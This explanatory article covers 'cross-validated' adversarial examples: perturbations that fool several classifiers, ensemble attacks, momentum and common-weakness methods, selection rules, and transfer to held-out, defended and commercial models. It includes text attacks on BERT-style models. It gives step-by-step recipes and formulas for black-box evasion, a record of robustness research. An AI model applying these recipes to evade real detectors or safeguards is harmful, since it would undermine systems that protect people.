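# Cross-validated adversarial examples: perturbations selected because they fool several networks

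## What does it mean for an adversarial example to fool several networks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a set limit, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer while the true answer stays the same. For example, a network might label a stop sign as a yield sign after a change to the picture that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers build such inputs to measure how robust a network is, and attackers can use them to get past a malware detector or a face-recognition gate.

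An adversarial example made on one network *transfers* when it also fools another, and many do. A researcher can select for transfer by keeping altered images that fool five separately trained networks and discarding those that fool only one or two. The images that remain are cross-validated adversarial examples. The hope is that an error shared by five networks reveals more than the quirks of one, which would make these images an especially hard test. But the images may be weaker than their record suggests, and a test built from them may be harder on some networks than on others for reasons unrelated to robustness.

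"Cross-validated adversarial examples" is not an established term. The usual terms in the literature are "transferable" for the examples, "ensemble-based" or "model ensemble" for the attacks, and "surrogate" or "substitute" models for the networks used to make the examples.

### One image and one small network

A handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, has 28 by 28 pixels, so a computer represents it as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns one of ten labels to such a list $x$. A small network can classify digits well. One example has two hidden layers of 100 units, where each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, followed by ten outputs that give a probability for each digit. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to lower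 a *loss* $\ell$, a number that is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a network with this structure, and it misclassified 1.64% of digits it had not seen.

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The tool for both is the gradient, which for an attack is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

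$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

Each pixel changes only slightly, but all 784 changes push the loss up. If the loss were linear near $x$, it would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its changes to the loss mostly cancel. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable but left about half of them correctly classified, while distortions of about 0.06, computed for the network being tested, left none correctly classified.

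Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the usual formal definition: for an image $x$ that a network $f$ classifies correctly, $x' = x + \delta$ is adversarial if $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The bars denote a measure of size, often the largest change at any one pixel. For colour photographs, a common limit on that change is 8/255 of the brightness range. Researchers don't usually check by eye that an altered image of a 3 still looks like a 3. They rely on the budget instead, which is reasonable when ε is small but less so as it grows.

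An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack is harder because it needs a particular wrong label, such as 8. Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target network (the one under test). A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses neither, though the attacker may still be able to submit images and see the network's answers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) but not the weights.

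### The first reports of transfer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", found that a perturbation made to fool one network can also fool others. The black-box case would be hopeless if networks had no weaknesses in common. The result was unexpected because a trained network's weights depend on random starting values, so the exact perturbation that fools it seemed likely to be an accident of one training run. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label, then gave the altered images to other networks.

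In one experiment, adversarial examples transferred fairly weakly between networks that had different settings but the same training data. Examples made on a network with two layers of 100 units fooled a network with two layers of 200 units 6.6% of the time, while examples made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Larger random noise added to the same images caused no errors in either network.

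In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues varied the training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. Then they altered the test images so that A misclassified every one. The table gives the share of these altered images that B and C also misclassified. Perturbation sizes are standard deviations per pixel.

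| Change to the test images | B (other layer sizes, same data as A) | C (same layer sizes, other data) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbations that fool A (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same perturbations scaled up to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The jump between the first row and the third comes from the size of the perturbation. The smallest perturbation that fools A stops just beyond A's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. Another network's boundary will lie slightly elsewhere, so the same perturbation may not cross it, but a longer step in the same direction crosses both boundaries. A transfer rate therefore means little without the perturbation size. B, which shared A's data, was far easier to fool than C, which shared A's layer sizes.

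Adversarial examples made using one network can also fool another that the attacker cannot inspect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) uploaded the MNIST training images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them and returned only labels. This classifier was about 95% accurate. They asked it to label 150 digit images and trained a *substitute network* on the answers. They then made new images by nudging the old ones in the directions that most changed the substitute's output, asked for labels again, and retrained. After six such rounds the substitute was only 81.2% accurate, but that was good enough for the attack. They used its gradients to alter 10,000 test digits by the gradient-sign method, with a budget of 0.3, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. When they started instead from 100 digits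 drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, it misclassified 78.72%.

Both rates count every altered image, including the roughly one in twenty that the service would probably have got wrong anyway. The perturbation size of 0.3 is also nearly ten times the 8/255 now common for photographs. More importantly, the substitute was trained on the target's answers, so it was in effect a rough copy of the target. Its success shows that answering queries is dangerous, but gives little evidence of what two networks with no contact would have in common.

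### From one substitute to several

An image that fools several substitute networks should be more likely to fool the target than an image that fools only one. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reported an early trial with images that mean nothing to people but that networks label with confidence. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. In a further experiment, images had to fool three networks together. Each image's score was the mean of the three confidences, and the median score was still 65.2%. These were not adversarial examples in the strict sense, since they had no source image and no true label. The mean can also mislead, because confidences of 98%, 97% and 1% average to about 65% even though the third network is not fooled.

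The reasoning behind the practice soon became standard. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the "basic idea" that an example that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool additional models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends attacking with examples that fool an ensemble of source models.

A cross-validated adversarial example is one that its maker kept because it fools several separately trained networks. The maker may have optimised it against all of them at once or tried it on each afterwards. Either way, it is cross-validated because it met the *selection rule*, the condition for entering the test set. The wording of that rule matters because "fools all five" may mean only that each network gives some wrong label, so a 3 that five networks label 8, 5, 2, 8 and 9 would qualify. It may also mean that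 all five give the same wrong label, which is a much stricter condition.

### Networks in the place of data

The term "cross-validated" comes from statistics and only partly fits here. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, fits a model on four, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. The error on the held-out part is informative only because that part wasn't used to fit the model.

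For adversarial examples, networks take the place of data. A model is good if its error is low on average over images it has not met. An adversarial example is good if the error it causes is high on average over networks it has not met:

$$\text{strength of } x' \;=\; \Pr_{f}\big[\, f(x') \neq y \,\big]$$

where $f$ is a network drawn at random from all those that some training procedure might produce. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, build a theory on this exchange of roles, with a graded loss in place of a simple right or wrong. The substitutes are a sample of networks, and the success rate on them is a sample average.

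Fooling all the substitutes does not by itself validate a perturbation. If the maker used their gradients to build it, success on them resembles accuracy on training data. If the maker only used them to select the winners, the problem is milder but still there. Suppose 1,000 altered images each have a 30% chance of fooling any given network, independently of the others. About two or three of them will fool all five substitutes, but each of those still has only a 30% chance of fooling a sixth network.

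Adversarial examples differ in how many networks they fool, so selection is not pure luck. Katzir and Elovici measured this with one substitute network and 100 target networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. They made 100 perturbations of each of 1,000 digits and recorded the share of targets that each perturbation fooled. Those shares had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples, but the standard deviation among perturbations of the same digit averaged only 0.02. Some digits were easy to make the networks misclassify. Selecting from this set could therefore have found examples that fool more networks, but much of the gain would have come from the choice of digit rather than from any special quality of the perturbation.

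An adversarial example may fool all five substitute networks through luck or because it is strong. To tell which, a researcher can test it on a *held-out network*, one that played no part in building or selecting the examples. With six networks, the researcher can imitate statistical cross-validation by building and selecting examples on five, testing them on the sixth, and then rotating which network is held out. But if the researcher then discards the examples that failed on the sixth, that network becomes another substitute, and the researcher needs a seventh for testing.

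### How separate is "separately trained"?

All of this assumes that the networks differ in some useful way, but "independently trained" networks can differ a little or a lot. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) order the possible changes from smallest to largest: new random starting weights with the same recipe, new training settings, a new architecture, a new training objective, and new data. They compared 82 image classifiers, mostly of similar accuracy, and counted the photographs that exactly one network of a pair classified correctly. That count rose with each step from the smallest change to the largest.

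*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reported in October 2025 that adversarial examples still transfer between models that differ only in their random seed, so fooling several such models shows little. Changing the architecture adds less than one might expect. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that they erred on largely the same images, whatever their design. On its measure, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the closest pair reached 0.793. Training data seems to matter more. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a network retrained on a restyled version of ImageNet overlapped less in its errors with the original network than two different architectures trained on the ordinary version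 did with each other. Both ImageNet studies measured errors on images that nobody had attacked, so they bear only indirectly on adversarial examples, but their results are consistent with those for networks B and C in the 2013 experiment.

Networks trained on separate data can still be fooled by the same adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five networks on five sets of 10,000 digits with no image in common. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the examples made on any one network fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time. A simpler case in Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) suggests why. Two very small models that learned to tell 3s from 7s on different samples ended up with similar weights, because a 3 differs from a 7 in the same places in any sample, and models with similar weights have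 similar adversarial examples.

Models developed separately by different companies may not fail independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard and 60% on another. These rates were about double what the baselines predicted or more, and the overlap was greater among the more accurate models. An image that fools five networks from one *model family*, a group with a common architecture, dataset or training method, may therefore have passed closer to one test than five.

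## How are these examples made and selected?

One way to make an adversarial example that fools several networks is to optimise a single perturbation against all the substitute networks together. This is called an ensemble attack, and it requires the gradients of every substitute. Another way is to produce many altered inputs by any method, test each on several networks, and keep those that fool enough of them. This filtering requires only the networks' predictions. Some makers need both methods, because an ensemble attack often fails to fool some of its own substitutes.

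### Choosing source images and substitutes

Experiments of both kinds usually start from images that every network classifies correctly. If a network mislabels the original photograph, its wrong answer on the altered one is little evidence of the perturbation's effect. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) proposed the ensemble attack and tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of its networks classified correctly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) applies the same condition to its 500 inputs.

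This condition can remove many images. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023), 7,308 of 10,000 test images met it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 4,542 of 10,000 met it. Selection therefore begins before any image is perturbed, and it favours images that are easy for networks to classify.

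The maker also has to choose the substitute networks, and often does so by intuition or at random. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a more deliberate method for object detectors. The maker calculates how similar each pair of candidates' gradients are on a sample of images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The maker starts with the least similar pair and adds other dissimilar networks until the group is large enough.

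### Building one perturbation against several networks

A typical ensemble attack goes as follows:

1. Set aside at least one network as the held-out network and use the others as substitutes.
2. Start from the source image and fix a perturbation budget, often 16/255 in this literature.
3. Run the current image through every substitute and combine their outputs into one loss.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss and move the image a small step in the direction that helps the attack.
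5. Pull back any pixel that has moved beyond the budget, then repeat from step 3, typically for ten rounds.
6. Test every finished image on the held-out network, and report the share that fools it.

Most of the research concerns steps 3 and 4. For a targeted attack, Liu and colleagues (2016) combined the outputs by averaging probabilities:

$$\min_{x'} \; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

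Here $p_i(x')$ is the probability that substitute $i$ assigns to the target label, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The last term penalises the distance $d$ between the altered image and the source image. In practice they set λ to zero and relied on the optimiser to stay near its starting point. The targeted images did not stay very close to their sources, differing by about 30 of 255 brightness levels (root mean square), whereas a budget of 8/255 lets no pixel change by more than 8 levels.

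This formula doesn't require any particular substitute to give the target label. In one run, the substitutes were three ResNets and GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the target label to only 63 of the 100 finished images. Requiring all four substitutes to give that label would therefore have kept at most 63 images.

### What to average

Suppose three substitute networks give the target label probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.02. The image fools the first two networks but not the third. The mean probability is about 0.62, so the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47. A single network that gave the target label a probability of 0.62 would have the same loss, so the attack appears to be going well.

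The maker could instead compute a loss for each network and average the losses. The three losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 3.91, and their mean is about 1.36. Nearly all of that comes from the third network, so the attack continues to adjust the perturbation mainly for that network.

A third option is to average the *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark, credit Liu's group with averaging probabilities and a later group led by Yinpeng Dong with averaging logits and losses. The table compares the three options for the example above. "Pressure" is how fast the combined loss falls as a network's logit for the target label rises. The loss and pressure in the logit row are calculated for a case with only two possible labels.

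| What the maker averages | Combined loss | Pressure on network 1 (0.95) | Pressure on network 2 (0.90) | Pressure on network 3 (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.47 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Logits | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Losses | 1.36 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.33 |

Averaging probabilities puts more than four times as much pressure on the second network, which the image already fools, as on the third. Averaging losses instead increases the pressure on the third network about thirtyfold. Averaging logits puts equal pressure on all three, though very large logits from one network can still hide the fact that another isn't fooled.

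The advantage of averaging losses depends on the attack being targeted. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss on the true label, and that loss has no upper limit. Suppose the three networks give the true label probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.98. Averaging losses puts less than a fortieth as much pressure on the third network, which still gets the image right, as on the first. The attack can keep raising the average loss by further lowering the true label's probability on networks it has already fooled.

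The best-known comparison of the three options used untargeted attacks. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018), Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked three networks at a time and tested the resulting examples on a fourth, rotating which network was held out. They did this with three update rules, which gave twelve comparisons. Averaging logits fooled the held-out network most often in all twelve, by 1.3 to 9 percentage points, and averaging losses came last in eleven. They suggest that logits preserve more detail about each network's output. The uneven pressure on networks not yet fooled may also contribute.

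### Momentum

The maker uses the gradient of the combined loss to change the image. One large step uses the gradient at the source image, which becomes less reliable further away. Many small steps follow the loss more closely, but they can produce an image that exploits a quirk of the substitute networks. Liu and colleagues (2016) found such a quirk when they mapped how five networks labelled altered versions of one photograph. The region where VGG-16 gave the correct label contained a small hole where it gave a wrong one. The other four networks had no such hole, so an image in it would fool only VGG-16.

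Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by carrying forward a running total of past gradients, a technique called momentum that is also common in training networks:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

$J$ is the combined loss and $g_t$ is the running total, which starts at zero. Gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so the division rescales each one to make the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. The number μ sets how much of the old total remains. With μ = 0 the method reduces to ordinary small steps, and with μ = 1, which worked best in their tests, it adds up all the rescaled gradients so far. Directions that persist across steps then outweigh those that appear only briefly. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so no pixel can change by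 more than the budget.

Momentum made a large difference even with one substitute. One test started with 1,000 images that all the networks in the study classified correctly, perturbed them using a network called Inception v3, and tried them on its successor, Inception v4. Images made with one large step fooled the successor 28.2% of the time, and images made with ten ordinary small steps fooled it 22.8% of the time. Adding momentum to the ten steps raised the rate to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues mention that the gain may also come from the size of the perturbations, because steadier steps produce a larger total perturbation within the same limit per pixel, and larger perturbations tend to transfer better.

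### Gradient conflict

Averaging works less well when the substitutes' gradients point in unrelated directions, and they usually do. Liu and colleagues (2016) found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular for most images. If $k$ gradients have the same length and are exactly perpendicular, their average is $1/\sqrt{k}$ as long, or half for four networks and 18% for thirty. The update rule uses only the sign of the average, so every pixel still moves by the full step. But each step improves the average loss by less, because it follows each network's own gradient less closely.

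Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with up to thirty substitutes in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They ran the momentum attack for ten steps and found that the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they added networks. They call this gradient conflict and suspect that it arises because the gradients of ordinarily trained networks point in more or less random directions. They say it can stop the optimisation completely. In their tests, however, the momentum attack with plain averaging still fooled target networks more often as the number of substitutes grew, though it did worse than methods designed to avoid the conflict.

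The most informative substitute networks are often the hardest to attack together. Substitutes that are nearly identical add little to a test, but *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that update directions differ widely between networks with different architectures, which makes their gradients hard to merge.

### The common weakness method

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, developed a method that tries to make the gradients agree. Suppose the attack aims to lower a loss $L_i$ on each substitute $i$. Near the current image $x$, that loss has a low point $p_i$, an altered image that works especially well against that substitute. Around the low point the loss is roughly

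$$L_i(x) \approx L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x - p_i)$$

where $H_i$ describes how sharply the loss curves. An image close to $p_i$ has a low loss on that network, and so does an image further away if the curve is flat. An unseen network will have its low point somewhere else. The best candidate should therefore be an image that lies close to the low points of all the substitutes, in a region where their losses are flat. Chen and colleagues call such an image a common weakness. To treat flatness and closeness separately, they assume that the two are uncorrelated across networks.

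Each round of the method has three stages:

1. Using the averaged logits, move the image slightly in the direction that makes the attack *worse*. The next stage then starts from a nearby bad point, which steers the search away from narrow valleys.
2. From there, take a small step against one substitute, then a small step against the next from wherever the last one ended, until every substitute has had a turn.
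3. Add the total movement to the momentum term and take the real step.

Stage 2 deals with gradient conflict by computing each gradient at the point the previous step reached, which slightly biases the total movement towards images where the substitutes' gradients agree. For the same number of rounds, the method takes about twice as much computation as the momentum attack.

The evidence that the common weakness method beats simple averaging is mixed. Chen and colleagues report large gains with six substitutes, especially against networks that had undergone *adversarial training* (training on adversarial examples to make a network more robust). Two of their six substitutes were networks of that kind. Wang and colleagues used four ordinary substitutes and got the opposite result. Across thirteen networks, including the four substitutes, simple averaging had a mean success rate of 66.8% and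 the common weakness method 59.7%. On the other nine networks, the means were 52.2% and 43.2%. The review still concludes that four more elaborate methods, including this one, outperform simple averaging, although only one of the four does so in its table, by 0.3 percentage points.

### Changing the substitutes at every step

Each extra substitute adds computing time and memory to every step, so most ensemble attacks have used fewer than five. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, point out that the substitutes can change between steps. Their selective ensemble attack draws a few networks at random from a larger pool, averages their logits, takes one momentum step, and then draws again. Training is similar, since it usually uses a different small batch of images at each step. Momentum suits this approach because it carries gradients from earlier networks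 into later steps.

The main experiment used four networks, drawn from a pool of twenty, at each of ten steps. With independent draws, about eighteen of the twenty networks take part at some point, but each step takes only as much computation as an ordinary attack on four, about a fifth of what using all twenty would take. Making 1,000 examples took 5.9 minutes, compared with 9.1 for the common weakness method and 92.9 for the slowest method tested, both with four fixed substitutes. The selective attack's average success rate was 88.4%, compared with 93.2% for using all twenty at every step and 72.6% for a fixed four.

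A smaller experiment separately varied the number of networks used at each step and the number used over the whole attack. With three networks per step, enlarging the pool from three to four raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 35.1%. Using all four at every step raised it only slightly further, to 35.2%, so almost all of the gain came from adding the fourth network to the pool.

How the attack draws networks also matters a little. With two networks per step, it did best (85.5%) when it used no network twice, so its ten steps covered all twenty in the pool. Independent draws, which would reach only about thirteen of the twenty, gave 83.5%. Learning which networks to draw did no better, at 83.0%.

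An image made this way has had some exposure to most of the networks in the pool, but it may not fool all of them. To call it cross-validated, the maker still has to run the finished image through the networks and apply a selection rule.

### Making many examples and keeping some

Filtering can start from the output of an ensemble attack or from any other supply of altered inputs:

1. Choose source inputs that every network classifies correctly, and set aside a held-out network.
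2. Make many candidates from each source input, by different methods or on different networks.
3. Run every candidate through the $k$ selection networks, and record each network's answer and its confidence.
4. Keep the candidates that meet a selection rule fixed in advance.
5. Test the survivors on the held-out network. Report how many candidates there were, how many survived, and what share of the survivors fooled it.

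Making candidates on more than one network helps because candidates from a single network reflect its particular training run, however many are made. Katzir and Elovici compared two substitutes that differed only in their random starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the two substitutes agreed about transfer only 27% of the time for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones.

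Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, give a small example of filtering with text. They took the sentence "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", which language models classify as negative. Using a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's answer, they picked out "poor" and replaced it with synonyms from a dictionary database. They then counted how many substitute models called each new version positive, and kept those that fooled at least half. Text has no brightness range to limit, so they limited the change to one word. Readers may disagree about whether a replacement such as "short stability" still means the same as "poor stability".

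Their appendix lists eight versions of the sentence and says how many of four models each one fooled. The choice of rule has a large effect on how many remain:

| Selection rule | Versions kept, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Fools at least one model | 8 |
| Fools at least two (the threshold of half) | 5 |
| Fools at least three (a majority) | 3 |
| Fools all four | 1 ("short") |

When the number of models is even, "at least half" is a looser requirement than a majority, because exactly half is enough. One of the versions that fooled a single model changed only the capital letter in "Poor".

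A rule that requires an example to fool all $k$ networks depends heavily on the most resistant one. In a separate test of twelve versions of the same sentence, eleven fooled the model BERT, four fooled Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. Because none fooled DistilBERT, the strict rule would have rejected all twelve. This dependence on individual networks can also make equally robust networks look different. A majority rule depends less on any single network, but it keeps examples that fail to fool some of the selection networks.

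The counts can also show how independent the networks' errors are. Suppose each of five networks errs on 60% of 1,000 candidates. If the errors are independent, about 78 candidates fool all five networks and about 683 fool a majority. If the networks always err on the same candidates, both counts are 600. When far more candidates fool all five networks than independence predicts, this suggests that the networks share errors, though it may only mean that some source inputs are much easier to attack than others.

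Counting fooled networks treats a narrow error and a confident one alike. In another of Chiramal and Soh's tests, the versions with "hapless", "short" and "inadequate" each fooled two of three models, BERT and ELECTRA, and so passed the threshold of half. BERT classified them as positive with 75% to 90% confidence, but ELECTRA's confidence was only 52.7%, 50.8% and 50.3%, just above the 50% at which the answer changes when there are two possible labels. A rule requiring at least two models to be fooled with at least 60% confidence would have rejected all three. Errors this narrow may disappear after a slight change to the model. The paper's count for "inadequate" also varies, with two models fooled in this test but only one in the appendix.

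Requiring a confidence margin leaves fewer examples, and it works best when the networks' confidence scores are comparable. If one network gives 90% confidence to answers that an equally accurate network gives 60%, the same margin is much harder to meet on the second network.

For the final check, Chiramal and Soh tested the version with "short" on three models that they say played no part in the selection, and it fooled all three. However, two of them, RoBERTa and Funnel, have the same names as models in the earlier test of twelve versions. RoBERTa's confidence in the wrong label was about 91% in both tests, so its result may well be the same one reported twice. Only XLM-RoBERTa was clearly new, and it labeled the sentence positive with 50.2% confidence.

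## Do examples that fool several networks also fool new ones?

A rewritten sentence that narrowly fools one new model is little evidence of how often such examples fool new networks. Results in larger tests ranged from no measurable effect to fooling the new network nearly 100% of the time. Success depends heavily on how closely the new network resembles the substitutes, and targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones.

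### Four networks attacked, one held out

Liu and colleagues (2016) ran the first large test when they proposed the ensemble attack. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They built adversarial examples against four networks and tested them on the fifth, holding out each network in turn. For comparison, they also attacked each network alone and tested the results on the other four.

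The table gives the share of the 100 images that fooled each held-out network. For targeted attacks, an image counts only if the network gave it the chosen wrong label. The ranges cover the four possible single substitutes.

| Held-out network | Untargeted, one substitute | Untargeted, four substitutes | Targeted, one substitute | Targeted, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
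| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

After an untargeted attack on four networks, the held-out network classified 0% to 6% of the images correctly, compared with 5% to 39% after an attack on one network.

Liu and colleagues' untargeted experiment directly tests cross-validated examples, although they didn't apply a selection rule. Every image fooled all four of its substitutes, so all of them would have passed even the strictest rule. In 486 of 500 trials, the image also fooled a held-out network.

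Targeted attacks transferred far less often, and they seem to transfer better when the substitutes include networks with a similar architecture. When the held-out network was a ResNet, the other two ResNets were among the substitutes, and the chosen label transferred 38% to 46% of the time. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar networks among their substitutes, and their rates were 24% and 11%. With only 100 images, chance alone could move a rate of 11% by about six points either way.

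The comparison between one substitute and four isn't quite fair, because the perturbations differed in size. In the untargeted case this strengthens the result, because the ensemble fooled more networks with smaller changes. Its images differed from their sources by about 17 brightness levels out of 255 (root mean square), compared with 22 to 24 for images made on one network. In the targeted case the ensemble's perturbations were larger, at about 30 levels compared with 23. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Liu and colleagues found that, for images made on one network, larger perturbations didn't make another network more likely to give them the target label.

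Even the smallest of these average changes is larger than today's common budget of 16/255 allows.

Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. They did not know its networks, training data or list of labels. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to their true content, and 2% received labels close to the intended one. For images made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge by eye which labels were close. The images made on four networks again had larger perturbations.

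### From four substitutes to sixty-four

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked how far this improvement goes. They collected 64 image classifiers with more than twenty kinds of architecture and drew random groups from them, ranging from a single network to the whole collection. Against each group they made targeted examples from 100 images, with a budget of 8/255 and the labels cat, car, ship, deer and bird as targets. They then tested the examples on seven networks outside the collection. A simple formula fits the results:

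$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \alpha \log T + C$$

$T$ is the number of substitutes. The slope α depends on the target network's architecture, and $C$ also depends on the target label and the attack's settings. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of $T$ adds the same amount, so going from 32 substitutes to 64 adds only as much as going from one to two. If each doubling added five percentage points, going from one substitute to 64 would add 30 points, and another 30 points would take 4,096 substitutes in total.

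The formula must fail eventually, because a success rate can't pass 100%. Untargeted attacks reach that limit so quickly that Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see a straight line. The line appeared only with attacks designed to reduce gradient conflict, such as the common weakness method. For their main results, they combined that method with random changes to the image's frequencies. In one comparison on three target networks, with car and ship as the target labels, this combination succeeded 58% to 79% of the time. Without the frequency changes, the method succeeded 36% to 69% of the time.

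When $T$ was small, the success rate varied widely depending on which networks were in the group. Two researchers who each pick three or four substitutes could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same target. Across all values of $T$, the measured rates typically differed from the fitted lines by five or six percentage points.

Success also rose with $T$ against defended networks, although all the substitutes were undefended. Liu and colleagues report gains, apparently in percentage points, of more than 70 against a network that removes noise from its inputs, more than 30 against DiffPure (which cleans images with a diffusion model), and more than 20 against adversarially trained networks.

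All of these classifiers, both substitutes and targets, were trained on ImageNet. The formula therefore describes the effect of adding more networks that share training data with the target, and it may not hold for targets trained on other data.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* found the same trend in a smaller study. Every attack it tested on nine vision transformers and eight convolutional networks did better as the number of substitutes rose from four to six to eight. (A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.) But the larger groups also included new architectures, so the gain may come from variety as much as from number.

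### Targets with a different design

The 2016 test used only convolutional networks. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested transfer from convolutional substitutes to targets that are not convolutional. They ran an untargeted momentum attack on four convolutional networks together, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. Each substitute misclassified at least 99.4% of the finished images. The individual rates imply that at least 98.8% of the images fooled all four, so the strictest selection rule would have removed almost none of them.

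By that record, these examples look as strong as the ones from 2016, but they fooled the four vision transformers in the benchmark only 32% to 68% of the time. The table compares them with examples from the same momentum attack and from a later method called GRA, each using ResNet-50 as the only substitute.

| Target | Momentum attack, ResNet-50 only | Momentum attack, four convolutional networks | GRA, ResNet-50 only |
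|---|---|---|---|
| Three other convolutional networks (mean) | 49.6% | 99.8% (substitutes) | 83.3% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% | 46.3% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% | 61.9% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% | 72.9% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% | 70.9% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Adding three substitute networks more than doubled the momentum attack's success on every transformer. But GRA's examples, made on one network, fooled more of the transformers than these multi-network examples did, and fewer of the convolutional networks. Someone who chose between the two sets by their results on convolutional networks would have picked the weaker set for transformers.

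Much of the adversarially trained network's 43.4% error rate under the ensemble attack probably comes from images it would have misclassified without an attack, which Wang and colleagues include in their count. Examples made by taking ordinary small steps on ResNet-50 hardly transfer to most networks, and they fooled ViT only 7.5% of the time, yet the adversarially trained network misclassified 39.7% of them.

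Mixing designs among the substitutes doesn't fully solve the problem. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* used two transformers and two convolutional networks as substitutes, and its attacks generally succeeded less often on hybrid architectures, which combine features of both.

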